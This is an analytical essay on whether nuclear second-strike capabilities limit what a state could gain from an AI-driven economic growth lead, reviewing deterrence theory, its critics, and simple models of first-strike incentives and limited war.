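# Whether nuclear deterrence limits what a state can gain from an AI-driven growth lead

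## The question, the positions and the basic terms

Advanced artificial intelligence may speed up economic growth in one country well before it does in others. Economic size has long been a main source of military strength, so a large enough lead might let that country dominate its rivals. But some rivals have nuclear weapons, and scholars disagree about how much a richer state could gain from a rival that can still destroy its cities.

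Suppose two states have economies of equal size and nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. One automates its office work, then its laboratories, then its factories, and some years later produces ten times as much as the other. What can it now make the other do?

The leading state might want a border province or better terms on trade and minerals. It might want the lagging state to stop arming an ally, or to stand aside while the ally falls. At the extreme, it might want to replace the lagging state's government. With ten times the output, it could buy more of nearly everything a state would use to press these demands, including ships, drones, satellites and subsidies for third countries. But the lagging state would still have its missiles, and its leaders would weigh the loss of a province very differently from a bad trade deal.

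Before 1945, the sizes of the two economies, together with their alliances, would have largely settled the matter, because a state's safety from invasion depended on its armed forces, which depended on population and industry. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Gaps of tenfold or more exist between nuclear powers today. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on issues Moscow cares about enough. An AI-driven gap could open much faster, and would probably bring new military technology with it.

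### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by making it expect that the action will fail, or that the losses or punishment it brings will outweigh the gain. A state can use a nuclear threat to deter an invasion or a blockade as well as a nuclear attack. Compellence is the use of threats to make a rival do something or give something up. In the case above, the leading state is mostly trying to compel and the lagging state to deter, unless the leading state takes what it wants and leaves its rival to decide whether to respond.

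Nuclear weapons suit this purpose partly because of their explosive power. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, stresses that a state can also use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army, so even a state that is losing badly on the ground can still do the damage.

Against another nuclear power, though, the threat works only if the weapons would survive that power's attack. Albert Wohlstetter wrote in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterring an attack means "being able to strike back in spite of it". Matching the enemy weapon for weapon is not enough, since one outdated bomb can destroy many jets and missiles on the ground. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Two hundred warheads provide almost none of this capability if they are stored at a single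 airfield, but a great deal if they are aboard a submarine that nobody can find. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry about that many. Mutual assured destruction is the situation in which two rivals each have a second-strike capability against the other.

How much retaliation counts as devastating is a political question, and specialists have argued about it for decades. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would still ruin the attacker. American policy has long leaned towards damage limitation, which means trying to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear forces could do without expecting to eliminate it. Its defenders see a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. The disagreement matters for the tenfold case because a rich state might be able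 to buy considerable damage limitation long before it could buy safety.

Nuclear powers base their long-range missiles mainly in silos, on mobile launchers and in submarines. A silo is an underground shaft whose location is known to adversaries, so it is hardened to survive anything but a direct or near-direct hit. Silos also have the fastest reaction time and the communications that are hardest to disrupt, as Pimpale notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). A government can therefore plan to fire its silo missiles on warning, after sensors detect an incoming attack and before the warheads land. It would have little time to do so, because land-based missiles take roughly half an hour to travel between the United States and Russia or China, and missiles from a submarine close to the coast would arrive much sooner.

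Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. Winter-Levy suggests this is partly because Americans would not tolerate nuclear weapons being driven past their houses. The trucks are easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are, so they survive by moving in short bursts and hiding under netting, under bridges and in tunnels.

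Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers must rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another underwater. Most specialists consider submarines the hardest nuclear forces to destroy, and Britain relies on them alone. Some states also keep bombers, which a government can launch at short notice and, unlike missiles, call back.

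Whether an arsenal would survive also depends on when it is attacked. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison, and most navies have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea, so most of an arsenal is at known locations. In a crisis, the launchers disperse and more of the submarines go to sea. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* therefore treats a surprise attack in peacetime as the most technically feasible one. A state with a secure second strike during a crisis might not have one in peacetime.

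Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security who gave the 80,000 Hours interview jointly with Winter-Levy, lists three ways in which a state could lose this capability:

- An attacker could destroy the weapons themselves, in what strategists call a disarming or "splendid" first strike.
- An attacker could disable the command and communications networks, so that surviving crews receive no order to fire.
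- An attacker could build missile defences strong enough to stop the retaliation in flight.

Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear forces and their command systems rather than its cities. An attacker could combine all of these methods, and the better its defences, the less complete its first strike would have to be.

### What a growth lead is

A growth lead is an advantage in total output and industrial capacity. A country can have a better AI model than its rivals without having a growth lead. Pimpale, writing in 2026, put the American lead over China in AI software at about seven months. Such a lead may vanish once a rival copies or steals the model. It becomes a growth lead only when firms and governments have used the models to build things such as power stations, robots and the factories that make more robots.

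A single new weapon is different from a growth lead. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre separates the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" from a broader shift in the instruments of national power. His example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at finding vulnerabilities in enemy networks that it allows a disarming first strike in cyberspace. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise treats a weapon that overwhelms every enemy system and a surge in industrial productivity as separate possibilities.

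The distinction affects how much warning the lagging state gets. Winter-Levy points out that other governments might never notice if the United States became much better at analysing intelligence it already collects. They would almost certainly notice a country filling the ocean with sensors or building an enormous missile defence system. A growth lead has its effect mostly through construction on that scale, which takes time and is visible to rivals.

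The categories overlap. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold. A state that pays a tenth of the old price for interceptors can buy as many as a state ten times richer could at the old price, even if its own national income has barely changed. Evidence about military costs is therefore relevant to the question even for readers who doubt that AI will transform whole economies.

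An economy growing at 3 percent a year takes about 78 years to multiply tenfold; at 26 percent it takes ten. In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers growth rates in the tens of percent plausible. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) takes seriously the idea that one country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

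Writers who expect a very large lead often say that it would bring a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough to give its holder "complete world domination". His definition doesn't specify how the holder would achieve this. Forethought explores a route without aggression, in which a country outgrows everyone else, and sets aside the possibility that others would intervene by force. Pimpale ties the term to nuclear weapons and says a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can incapacitate every other state's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A country could meet Forethought's economic test but fail Pimpale's military one, and the tenfold case concerns what such a country could gain from its position. On this evidence, Winter-Levy is right to complain that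 the term is underspecified and conflates several different things.

### Three answers

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that deterrence limits the value of the lead. The leading state may gain a great deal economically and militarily, but as long as the lagging state can retaliate, the leader cannot impose its will on matters the lagging state regards as vital, such as its territory or the survival of its government. The two authors think second-strike forces will probably last, but say very rapid AI progress could change their assessment. Fearon takes a firmer position on growth driven by artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. He argues that even massive growth of this kind would give a country no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, at least in the classical sense of being able to take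 the adversary's territory.

Aschenbrenner believes that a large enough lead would defeat nuclear deterrence. He expects the first state to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to gain an advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", and he thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance. Pimpale reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion from weaker assumptions. His scenario requires AI to take over most of the intellectual labour in military engineering, but it doesn't require superintelligence or progress in robotics. He estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to turn it into the ability to disarm a rival.

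The two camps agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Winter-Levy says that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it could give a state an unrivalled capacity to threaten and coerce. He and Pimpale disagree mainly on factual questions: whether submarines will stay hidden, what interceptors will cost and how quickly a threatened state can adapt.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are unsure whether AI could disable a nuclear arsenal. They argue that even if it could not, the state with AGI would become much better at winning proxy wars, in which nuclear powers fight through or over third countries and by convention don't use their nuclear weapons. If America lost the AI race, it could still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invasion of its own soil, but probably not against Chinese expansion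 in the South China Sea. On this account, deterrence protects only core interests, and the loser gives up "the power to police the globe".

Goldstein and Salib differ from Winter-Levy and Lalwani here only in degree. Both pairs expect a surviving arsenal to protect the homeland. They differ in emphasis over smaller stakes, and so over the nuclear threshold, the level of provocation at which a state would use nuclear weapons or seriously risk their use. In the tenfold case, Aschenbrenner's reasoning implies that the lagging state eventually gives up the province, the ally and anything else the leading state asks for. Goldstein and Salib's reasoning implies that it keeps the province but loses the ally. Winter-Levy and Lalwani would also expect it to keep the province, but the ally might be safe too in their view if the lagging state cared about it enough to run a nuclear risk.

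Some writers combine these positions. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, argues that a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a state time, which is useful only if the state can use it to build its own AI. The essay therefore expects China to keep its deterrent against the United States. It expects Russia, which has almost no AI industry, to fall behind in growth over the years until it becomes vulnerable to political collapse, without anyone needing to disarm it first.

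### The available evidence

No two nuclear powers have exchanged nuclear strikes, and Japan, the only country to suffer nuclear attack, had no nuclear weapons in 1945. No economy has yet gone through an AI-driven growth explosion, so all the evidence is indirect. Theorists have worked out what deterrence ought to achieve between unequal states, and economists have modelled how far a lead might grow and how unequal rivals might bargain. Engineers and physicists have estimated what it would take to find submarines or shoot down missiles. Political scientists have compiled statistics on crises between nuclear powers, and historians can examine rivals with very unequal economies. Researchers have run war games and surveys with officials and members of the public. Governments' weapons programmes also give some indication of what officials fear.

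These sources address different parts of the dispute. A study of submarine detection is directly relevant to the disagreement between Pimpale and Winter-Levy, but it can't show whether a president would risk a city for an ally. Past crises and war games are better evidence on that question. Pimpale keeps his technical analysis qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret or hard to calculate independently. Fearon raises a more fundamental objection, that there is no real test data for forecasts about a disarming strike. He argues that even a very capable AI would therefore have to rely on simulations full of assumptions, and its users would struggle to tell a good forecast from a misleading one. A government tempted to act on its lead would face the same difficulty because it could not rehearse the attack on its rival's actual submarines.

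## Deterrence theory on wealth and political power

Winter-Levy and Lalwani rely on a body of theory called the nuclear revolution. Its central claim is that under mutual assured destruction neither side can win a war against the other, so the economic and military strength that used to decide their disputes matters much less. Scholars developed the theory between 1946 and about 1990, mostly with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind.

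### The nuclear revolution

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, described them as weapons for aggressors. The strategist Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, answered that this was true only if the attacker had no retaliation to fear. Otherwise, even a victorious attacker would suffer more destruction than any defeated nation in history, and no victory would be worth that. Having more bombs than the enemy, or better defences, would therefore make "relatively little difference". Brodie concluded that the main purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, now had to be to prevent them.

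Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation, or even the attacker's belief in one, was enough to deter an attack. But he also thought one power might get far ahead in the aircraft or rockets that carry the bombs, and he expected such leads to stop mattering only above "a certain common level". His theory therefore depended from the start on the weaker state's weapons being good enough to reach their targets.

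In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis says that a country wins a war if it ends up better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the fighting. Britain and France won the Second World War in this sense, although it left them worse off than before, because a Nazi victory would have been worse still. No country could win an all-out nuclear war in this sense. Jervis therefore objected to American officials judging the nuclear balance by which country would be in better shape afterwards, as in a secret 1972 White House memorandum. He called this approach "apolitical" because the officials did not compare the destruction with what the war was about. A state with ten times its rival's output might well rebuild faster after a nuclear exchange and still be much worse off than if it had given up the province it fought over.

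Kenneth Waltz took the strongest position, arguing in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that countries with conventional weapons worry about winning or losing, while countries with nuclear weapons worry about surviving. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) held that nuclear weapons can give their owners "security at reasonable cost". The historian Marc Trachtenberg, a critic, quotes him in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* as believing that even a small chance of landing a highly destructive attack is enough to deter. If Waltz is right, a lagging state can afford deterrence almost regardless of how much richer the leader is, because it doesn't need to match the leader's forces.

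Avey (2023) reviews the debate in *Just Like Yesterday?* and explains what the theory implies for growth leads. Before nuclear weapons, a state had reason to attack a faster-growing rival before the rival turned its growth into military advantage. Mutual assured destruction removes this reason. States can also accept trade deals from which the other side gains more, because the extra gain won't tip a military balance. *Variable MADness* quotes Jervis's own summary of the theory, which includes the prediction that neither the nuclear nor the conventional military balance will do much to determine who gets their way politically.

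### The balance of resolve

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that if military strength doesn't settle disputes between nuclear powers, willingness to run risks does. A government cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a province when its rival would destroy its cities in return. But it can take steps that make such a war more likely to start by accident or loss of control, such as putting forces on alert or sending ships into a blockade. Each side can raise this risk until the other backs down. The "balance of resolve" refers to which side cares more about the dispute and will accept the greater risk.

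An example with invented numbers shows why wealth need not decide which side backs down in a nuclear crisis. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units of value in a nuclear war, and the lagging state values a disputed province at 200 units while the leading state values it at 20. The lagging state should stand firm as long as the chance of war stays below 20 percent, because a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as the certain loss of 200. By the same reasoning, the leading state should give up at 2 percent. Neither threshold depends on the size of the two economies. If growth affects the outcome at all, it may make the leading state more cautious, since a richer country has more to lose. Wealth can still matter when the stakes are lower. If the dispute is over tariffs that would lose the lagging state only 5 units, it should give way before the leader does, and the leader might pay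 it to agree.

Most theorists expect the state defending the status quo to care more about the outcome, so they expect deterrence to succeed more often than compellence. Jervis thought defenders already had this advantage before 1945 and that mutual vulnerability magnified it. He also argued that a state with local military superiority cannot safely use it to drive a defender out of areas where the defender has strong interests, because the fighting might escalate quickly.

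This part of the theory has weaknesses that matter for AI. The two sides may disagree about who is defending what. If the leading state surrounds its rival's coast with sensors that it calls defensive, the rival may see them as a step towards disarming it. Both governments may also believe that they have more resolve and expect the other to yield. Avey notes some tension within the theory, because its main prediction is that war becomes less likely, yet war becomes more likely if both sides compete in taking risks. The balance of resolve gives a reason to expect the lagging state to keep its vital interests, but the two sides may not agree in time on what those are.

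### Winter-Levy and Lalwani on AI

Winter-Levy and Lalwani applied this reasoning to AI in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), and again in their 80,000 Hours interview of March 2026. Winter-Levy describes a shift from a balance of power to a "balance of nerves". He thinks this limits coercion, because a rival whose vital interests are threatened can respond by raising the risk of nuclear escalation or a nuclear accident.

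Lalwani and Winter-Levy say a very advanced state might get around nuclear weapons through economic pressure, cyber operations or propaganda. But they point out that states have tried all three against nuclear-armed opponents, including North Korea, with very mixed results. They also argue that the lagging state doesn't need equally good AI to protect its deterrent, because many ways of hiding weapons are cheap and simple. Since the attacker has to find nearly all the weapons at once, the defender needs only to make it doubt that it has found them.

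Their confidence depends on whether the threatened state adapts faster than AI progress turns into a usable military advantage. If it doesn't, a "window of vulnerability" opens, and Winter-Levy accepts that AI going from subhuman to superhuman ability within weeks or months could open one. Even then, he expects institutions to slow the leader down, because armed forces would have to test the new systems, rewrite their doctrine and plan an operation with thousands of steps, all without alarming the rival.

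Lalwani and Winter-Levy also doubt that a state able to disarm its rival would do so, or could use that ability to control it. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe this and stake the country on it. Winter-Levy adds that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both. These examples are weaker than the rest of the argument because neither opponent had nuclear weapons. They show how hard it is to govern a hostile population from outside, but they are little evidence of what deterrence adds. A leading state might also want much less than control of its rival's population. For example, it might only want the rival to stop protecting a neighbour.

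Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not think the world would be safe even if they are right. To keep its deterrent, a lagging state might drive its missile trucks faster, communicate with its forces less, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each of these steps makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of an accident.

### The critics

The theory has always had critics. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso 2021) divides them into those who think the nuclear revolution was always a myth, those who think Cold War policymakers tried to act on it and failed, and those who think it may explain the Cold War but not the behaviour of newer nuclear states. The most influential recent critics point out that the superpowers kept competing for superiority, when they should have stopped if nuclear weapons had made it useless. Brendan Green, whose *The Revolution that Failed*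 (2020) draws on declassified documents from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations, writes that the superpowers "don't appear to have believed" the theory. Its defenders have often blamed the competition on muddled thinking or bureaucratic interests, but Green thinks the superpowers had good strategic reasons for it.

One such reason is that mutual vulnerability can come and go. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the survivability of arsenals has varied over time, and that AI, better sensors and more accurate missiles are now eroding it. They also set a higher standard for deterrence than Brodie or Waltz did, holding that a state is safe from nuclear attack only if its arsenal "cannot be destroyed in any conceivable disarming strike". An arsenal that falls short of this standard may still deter an attack in peacetime, when striking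 first looks reckless, but once a war has begun, the enemy has both a motive and an opportunity to destroy it. Lieber and Press think the small Soviet arsenal of the 1950s made an American attack less likely but would have made a war far worse for the Soviet Union. On their account, a lagging state whose forces had slowly become vulnerable might notice little change until the first serious crisis.

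Green's argument is the most relevant to a growth lead. He argues that a state that can produce military power more efficiently than its rival gains from competing even if it never achieves a disarming strike. The rival has to divert money to keep up and may eventually change its foreign policy. According to Avey, it may stop contesting a region, start fewer crises or abandon an arms programme. Wealth can therefore bring political change without defeating deterrence, but none of these changes involves the rival giving up its territory or its government. If Green is right, the leading state gains more than Waltz would expect and much less than Aschenbrenner expects.

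Other critics emphasise alliances. The historian Francis Gavin argues that if the United States had accepted mere nuclear equality with the Soviet Union, few of its allies would have believed its promise to risk American cities for them. Superiority may therefore have given Washington influence over its allies rather than its enemies. Another objection is the stability-instability paradox, the idea that secure nuclear arsenals make smaller wars safer to start.

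All these critics accept that nuclear-armed states are less likely to fight major wars against each other. Avey argues that the critics' own accounts support one of the theory's main mechanisms, because fear of accidental escalation restrains even governments seeking an advantage. He also notes that the pressure to compete varies among states. The remaining disagreement is about how much a state can gain without a major war, and whether this fear lasts if one side becomes much better at counterforce.

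### Two cities or twenty

Supporters of damage limitation argue that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty, and that a government that expects to lose only two can make more believable threats.

In the invented example above, suppose the leading state's growth pays for sensors, accurate missiles and interceptors that cut its expected losses from 1,000 units to 100. It still values the province at only 20, but it can now tolerate a 20 percent chance of war instead of 2 percent, as much as the lagging state can. Damage limitation would therefore let wealth affect the contest of resolve again, well before the leader could disarm its rival completely. Followers of Jervis would reply that harm doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of warheads, because beyond some point a country that has lost its capital and its main ports has lost most of what it was fighting for.

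*Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026) describes the dispute as of July 2026. American war plans include the option of striking an adversary's nuclear forces, command systems and political leadership first to limit the damage from its attack. This strategy, called counterforce, is mainly meant to reassure allies. Estonia, for example, is more likely to believe an American promise to defend it with nuclear weapons if American leaders think the United States could survive the resulting war. Russia also pursues counterforce, but the other seven nuclear-armed states do not.

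Opponents consider the effort futile because a rival can always take steps to keep its forces survivable. Planners generally aim two warheads at each missile silo, so every hundred silos China builds would require two hundred of the about 1,800 warheads the United States now deploys. Acton and Panda expect China and Russia to match any American build-up, leaving the United States with no superiority.

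Part of their reasoning might not apply to a leading state with ten times its rival's output. They stress how little American industry can currently produce. The government aims to make 80 plutonium cores for warheads a year, but its Los Alamos laboratory has recently made fewer than ten. In some Cold War years, the United States made between one and two thousand. An AI-driven growth lead would ease this kind of shortage. Whether the lagging state could still respond would then depend on how much each countermeasure cost it.

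Acton and Panda don't try to settle the main dispute because there is so little direct evidence. They are more definite about political influence, concluding that nuclear weapons probably bring some, but that the effect is weak and mostly benefits states that are otherwise weak. The lagging state would therefore gain more political influence from its arsenal than the leader would, though Ukraine's refusal to give in to Russian nuclear threats suggests that the lagging state could not use its arsenal to demand very much.

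### When a first strike would pay

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for the temptation to strike first. Tan's main subject is the race to build AGI, and the formula describes a nuclear standoff for contrast. Let V be the value to the attacker of disarming its rival, π the probability that the strike works, D the cost of the catastrophe if it fails, and I the cost of mounting it, which the attacker pays either way. The expected payoff from striking is πV − (1−π)D − I. Waiting preserves the status quo, which Tan sets at zero. The attacker is indifferent when the two payoffs are equal, which happens when the prize reaches the threshold

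V* = (I + (1−π)D) / π

A prize worth less than V* is not worth the gamble. The table uses I = 10 and two values of D. The higher value could represent the loss of twenty cities, and the lower value the loss of two.

| Probability that the strike works (π) | V* if D = 1,000 | V* if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 122 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 11 |

If AI raises π from 0.5 to 0.9, the prize needed to justify a strike falls by almost nine-tenths. A further rise to 0.99 divides it by six. If damage limitation cuts D to a tenth while π stays at 0.5, the required prize falls to 120, about as far as it would if π rose to 0.9. Both schools can use the formula, but they disagree about D. Waltz's followers think it is so large that even a π of 0.99 would not tempt anyone to strike, while supporters of damage limitation think it can vary a great deal.

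A lagging state should probably spend its money on hiding its forces rather than on making its weapons more destructive. If the leader's π has risen from 0.9 to 0.99, the lagging state could restore the old threshold of 122 by making its surviving weapons about eleven times as destructive, with D at 11,100. It could also hide its forces well enough to bring π back down to 0.9, which is probably far cheaper.

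Whether AI would raise π is disputed. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two views. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike, while Edward Geist thinks AI may do more to help states deceive each other and so preserve deterrence.

Tan assumes that governments are neutral about risk, which few leaders would be with their own cities at stake. The formula also treats π as known. Suppose the AI system advising Lalwani's president estimates a 99 percent chance of success, but the president thinks there is only an even chance that the estimate is right, and that otherwise the true chance is 50 percent. The effective π is then 0.745, and the threshold rises from 20 to about 356. Much of the deterrence therefore comes from doubt about the forecast,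 as Brodie's remark about belief implies.

Waiting may not be worth zero, either. Jervis noted that a state can rationally start a war it expects to lose if it thinks not fighting would be worse. With π at 0.9 and D at 1,000, a government that values waiting at −100 would strike for a prize of about 11 instead of 122. A government that values waiting at +100 would need a prize of 233. A state whose economy pulls further ahead every year normally values waiting positively. Its growth may make a first strike more feasible, but it also gives the state a good reason to leave things as they are. The lagging state is more likely to see waiting as a loss, although it has much less chance of a successful strike.

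### Whether an AI lead removes the second strike

Tan doesn't think nuclear deterrence carries over to the AI race. In his model, the first country to deploy AGI takes nearly all of the AGI's value, but both countries suffer equally if it escapes control. Holding back wouldn't spare a country from that catastrophe, so fear of it gives neither side a reason to wait. Tan also claims that the loser of a successful race has no credible second strike, because AGI will give the winner "absolute domination" in every domain.

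Tan assumes this last claim rather than deriving it from the model. He sets S, the share of AGI's value that the second country keeps, close to zero based on Bostrom's account of superintelligence. He doesn't analyze what would happen to the loser's submarines or missiles, and a country that earned nothing from AGI could still be able to destroy the winner's cities. The model also ends when the first country deploys its AGI, so it leaves out the years that Pimpale thinks it would take to build a disarming capability, and anything the loser might do in that time.

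The assumption also affects the race to deploy AGI. Tan's threshold for deployment is I/((1−2S)π), where π now means the probability that the AGI stays under control. With I at 10 and π at 0.9, the threshold is about 11 when the loser keeps nothing (S = 0) and 56 when it keeps 40 percent (S = 0.4), and it rises without limit as S approaches one half. If deterrence helped the loser secure a share of the gains, states would have less reason to rush under Tan's equations.

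In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. First, it must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, because otherwise other states would build their own systems and keep up, or interfere before the leader finished. Second, it must undermine existing deterrents, above all an adversary's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions for the sake of argument, to show that anyone who believes them should fear a race. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

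The second condition is hard to dispute. If the lagging state can still retaliate, the leader may have great advantages but not a decisive one. The first condition is less secure. Katzke and Futerman argue that gradual progress lets rivals keep up, but a tenfold growth lead means by definition that the rival has not kept up. A leader whose capabilities rise slowly could still outpace a lagging state that sees the threat coming but is too poor or too badly governed to respond. Winter-Levy's comparison of speeds is the better test because it depends only on whether the threat grows faster than the lagging state can adapt.

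## Theory of conflict below the nuclear threshold

Strategists worried about conflicts too small to justify nuclear retaliation long before anyone connected such conflicts with AI. Krepon, in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, traces the worry to 1954, when the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and "limited war pursued by widespread local aggression" more likely. If he was right, a leading state could take a great deal through local aggression without attacking its rival's homeland.

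### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the idea its standard form in a 1965 essay, and Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* explains his reasoning. If both sides have a second-strike capability, launching strategic nuclear weapons first is suicidal, whether the purpose is to disarm the enemy or to punish it for a conventional invasion. Neither side can then credibly threaten a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Conventional conflict therefore resembles conflict in a world without nuclear weapons, and the state with the stronger conventional forces is free to use them.

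Snyder concluded that a more stable "balance of terror" would make the overall balance less stable at lower levels of violence. He thought this applied even to limited uses of nuclear weapons. Jervis restated the paradox in almost the same terms in 1984, writing that stability at the level of all-out nuclear war reduces stability at lower levels.

Snyder was thinking of Europe. According to *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005), NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions in 1955. The Soviet Union had about 30 in Eastern Europe and at least 60 more in its own western regions, although later analysts questioned how large its advantage was. The United States made up the difference by threatening nuclear retaliation. As the Soviet arsenal grew, it became hard to believe that an American president would sacrifice American cities for West Germany. In the tenfold case, the leading state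 is in the Soviet position and the lagging state is in NATO's.

Jervis came to doubt that the stability-instability paradox fully explained how nuclear weapons affect smaller conflicts. In a 1988 article, he argued that a crisis or a limited use of force could turn into all-out war within days or hours, even if neither side wanted it to. In a long conventional war, governments can negotiate before the losses become unbearable, but in a nuclear crisis they may not have time. Fear of escalation should therefore restrain small conflicts as well as large ones. Jervis pointed out that the superpowers had gone more than 25 years with at most one severe crisis, the 1973 confrontation. But he acknowledged that states had attacked the allies of nuclear powers, as China did when it invaded Vietnam. The caution he described was strongest when the superpowers faced each other directly.

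The two readings favour different states. Kapur points out that if a small war is very unlikely to become nuclear, the weaker side's arsenal gives it little protection and the stronger side can act boldly. If a small war could well become nuclear, the stronger side has to hold back, and the weaker side can start limited fights under the protection of its nuclear weapons, as he thinks Pakistan has done against India. What a state can gain from a growth lead therefore depends largely on how likely a limited war is to escalate, and on whether the leading state can reduce that likelihood.

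### Powell's model

In most models of nuclear brinkmanship, who backs down depends on resolve and not on military strength. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) includes both. In its model, a challenger decides how much force to bring to a dispute. More force improves its chance of winning but also raises the risk that the fighting will become nuclear. The defender can then add to this risk, as in Schelling's account of brinkmanship.

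Powell finds that the more likely the defender is to care more about the dispute, the less force the challenger uses. Powell also finds that if the risk of escalation rises more steeply with the amount of force, large conflicts become less likely and small ones more likely.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the leading state values a disputed territory at 20 units and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Its payoff from fighting is its chance of winning times 20, minus the risk of nuclear war times 1,000. In the mild case, the risk of nuclear war is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 percent for small, medium and large forces. In the steep case, it is 0.2, 1 and 3 percent. The last column keeps the steep risks but assumes that growth has raised the leading state's chances of winning to 60, 90 and 98 percent.

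| Force used | Original chance of winning | Payoff, mild risk | Payoff, steep risk | Payoff, steep risk after growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 5.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Medium | 60% | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Large | 90% | 16 | −12 | −10.4 |

The leader does best with the large force when the risk of escalation is mild, and with the small one when it is steep. In the steep case, fear of escalation makes the war smaller but doesn't prevent it, so Snyder and Jervis could both be partly right. Growth doesn't change the leader's choice in that case, because a large war is still too dangerous, but it more than doubles what the leader can expect from a small one.

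The lagging state can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war until the leader's expected gain disappears. Suppose that both sides would lose the same amount in a nuclear war, that the risks are small, and that losses from conventional fighting are small. If p is the leader's chance of winning the conventional fight, the lagging state will run the necessary risk only if it values the territory more than p/(1−p) times as much as the leader does. If the conventional odds are even, the lagging state needs to value the territory only slightly more than the leader does. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, the lagging state has to value it more than nine times as much, and at 95 percent, more than 19 times.

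Wealth had no effect on who backed down in the earlier example of the province, but that example left out conventional fighting. The lagging state valued the province ten times as much as the leader did, so with fighting included, it would still resist if the leader had a 90 percent chance of winning, but not at 95 percent. This probably understates how safe the province is, because the calculation assumes the lagging state accepts defeat on the battlefield. A government losing its own territory could keep raising the nuclear risk after its army had lost, but it is much less likely to do so for an ally.

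### Whether more force means more risk

The leader gains in the last column because its growth improves its odds without adding to the danger. Only some purchases would have this effect. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if the challenger has a limited option, one that can succeed militarily without crossing the escalation thresholds the challenger wants to respect. Drones that sink an invasion fleet at sea might be such an option, but bombers that destroy air bases deep inside the enemy's territory probably would not be, even if they were more effective.

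Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disputes Powell's assumption that adding force always adds risk. In Schram's model, a war between unequal armies ends quickly, and a short war leaves less time for accidents, misread warnings or attacks on command systems. The chance that a war becomes nuclear is

np(1−p) / (np(1−p) + α)

where p is one side's chance of winning, n is the rate at which nuclear accidents and unintended escalation occur, and α governs how fast wars end by conventional means. If n is a tenth of α, an evenly matched war has about a 2.4 percent chance of becoming nuclear. At odds of 90 to 10 the chance falls to 0.9 percent, and at 99 to 1 it falls to 0.1 percent. A very large growth lead could then make limited war both easier to win and safer to fight.

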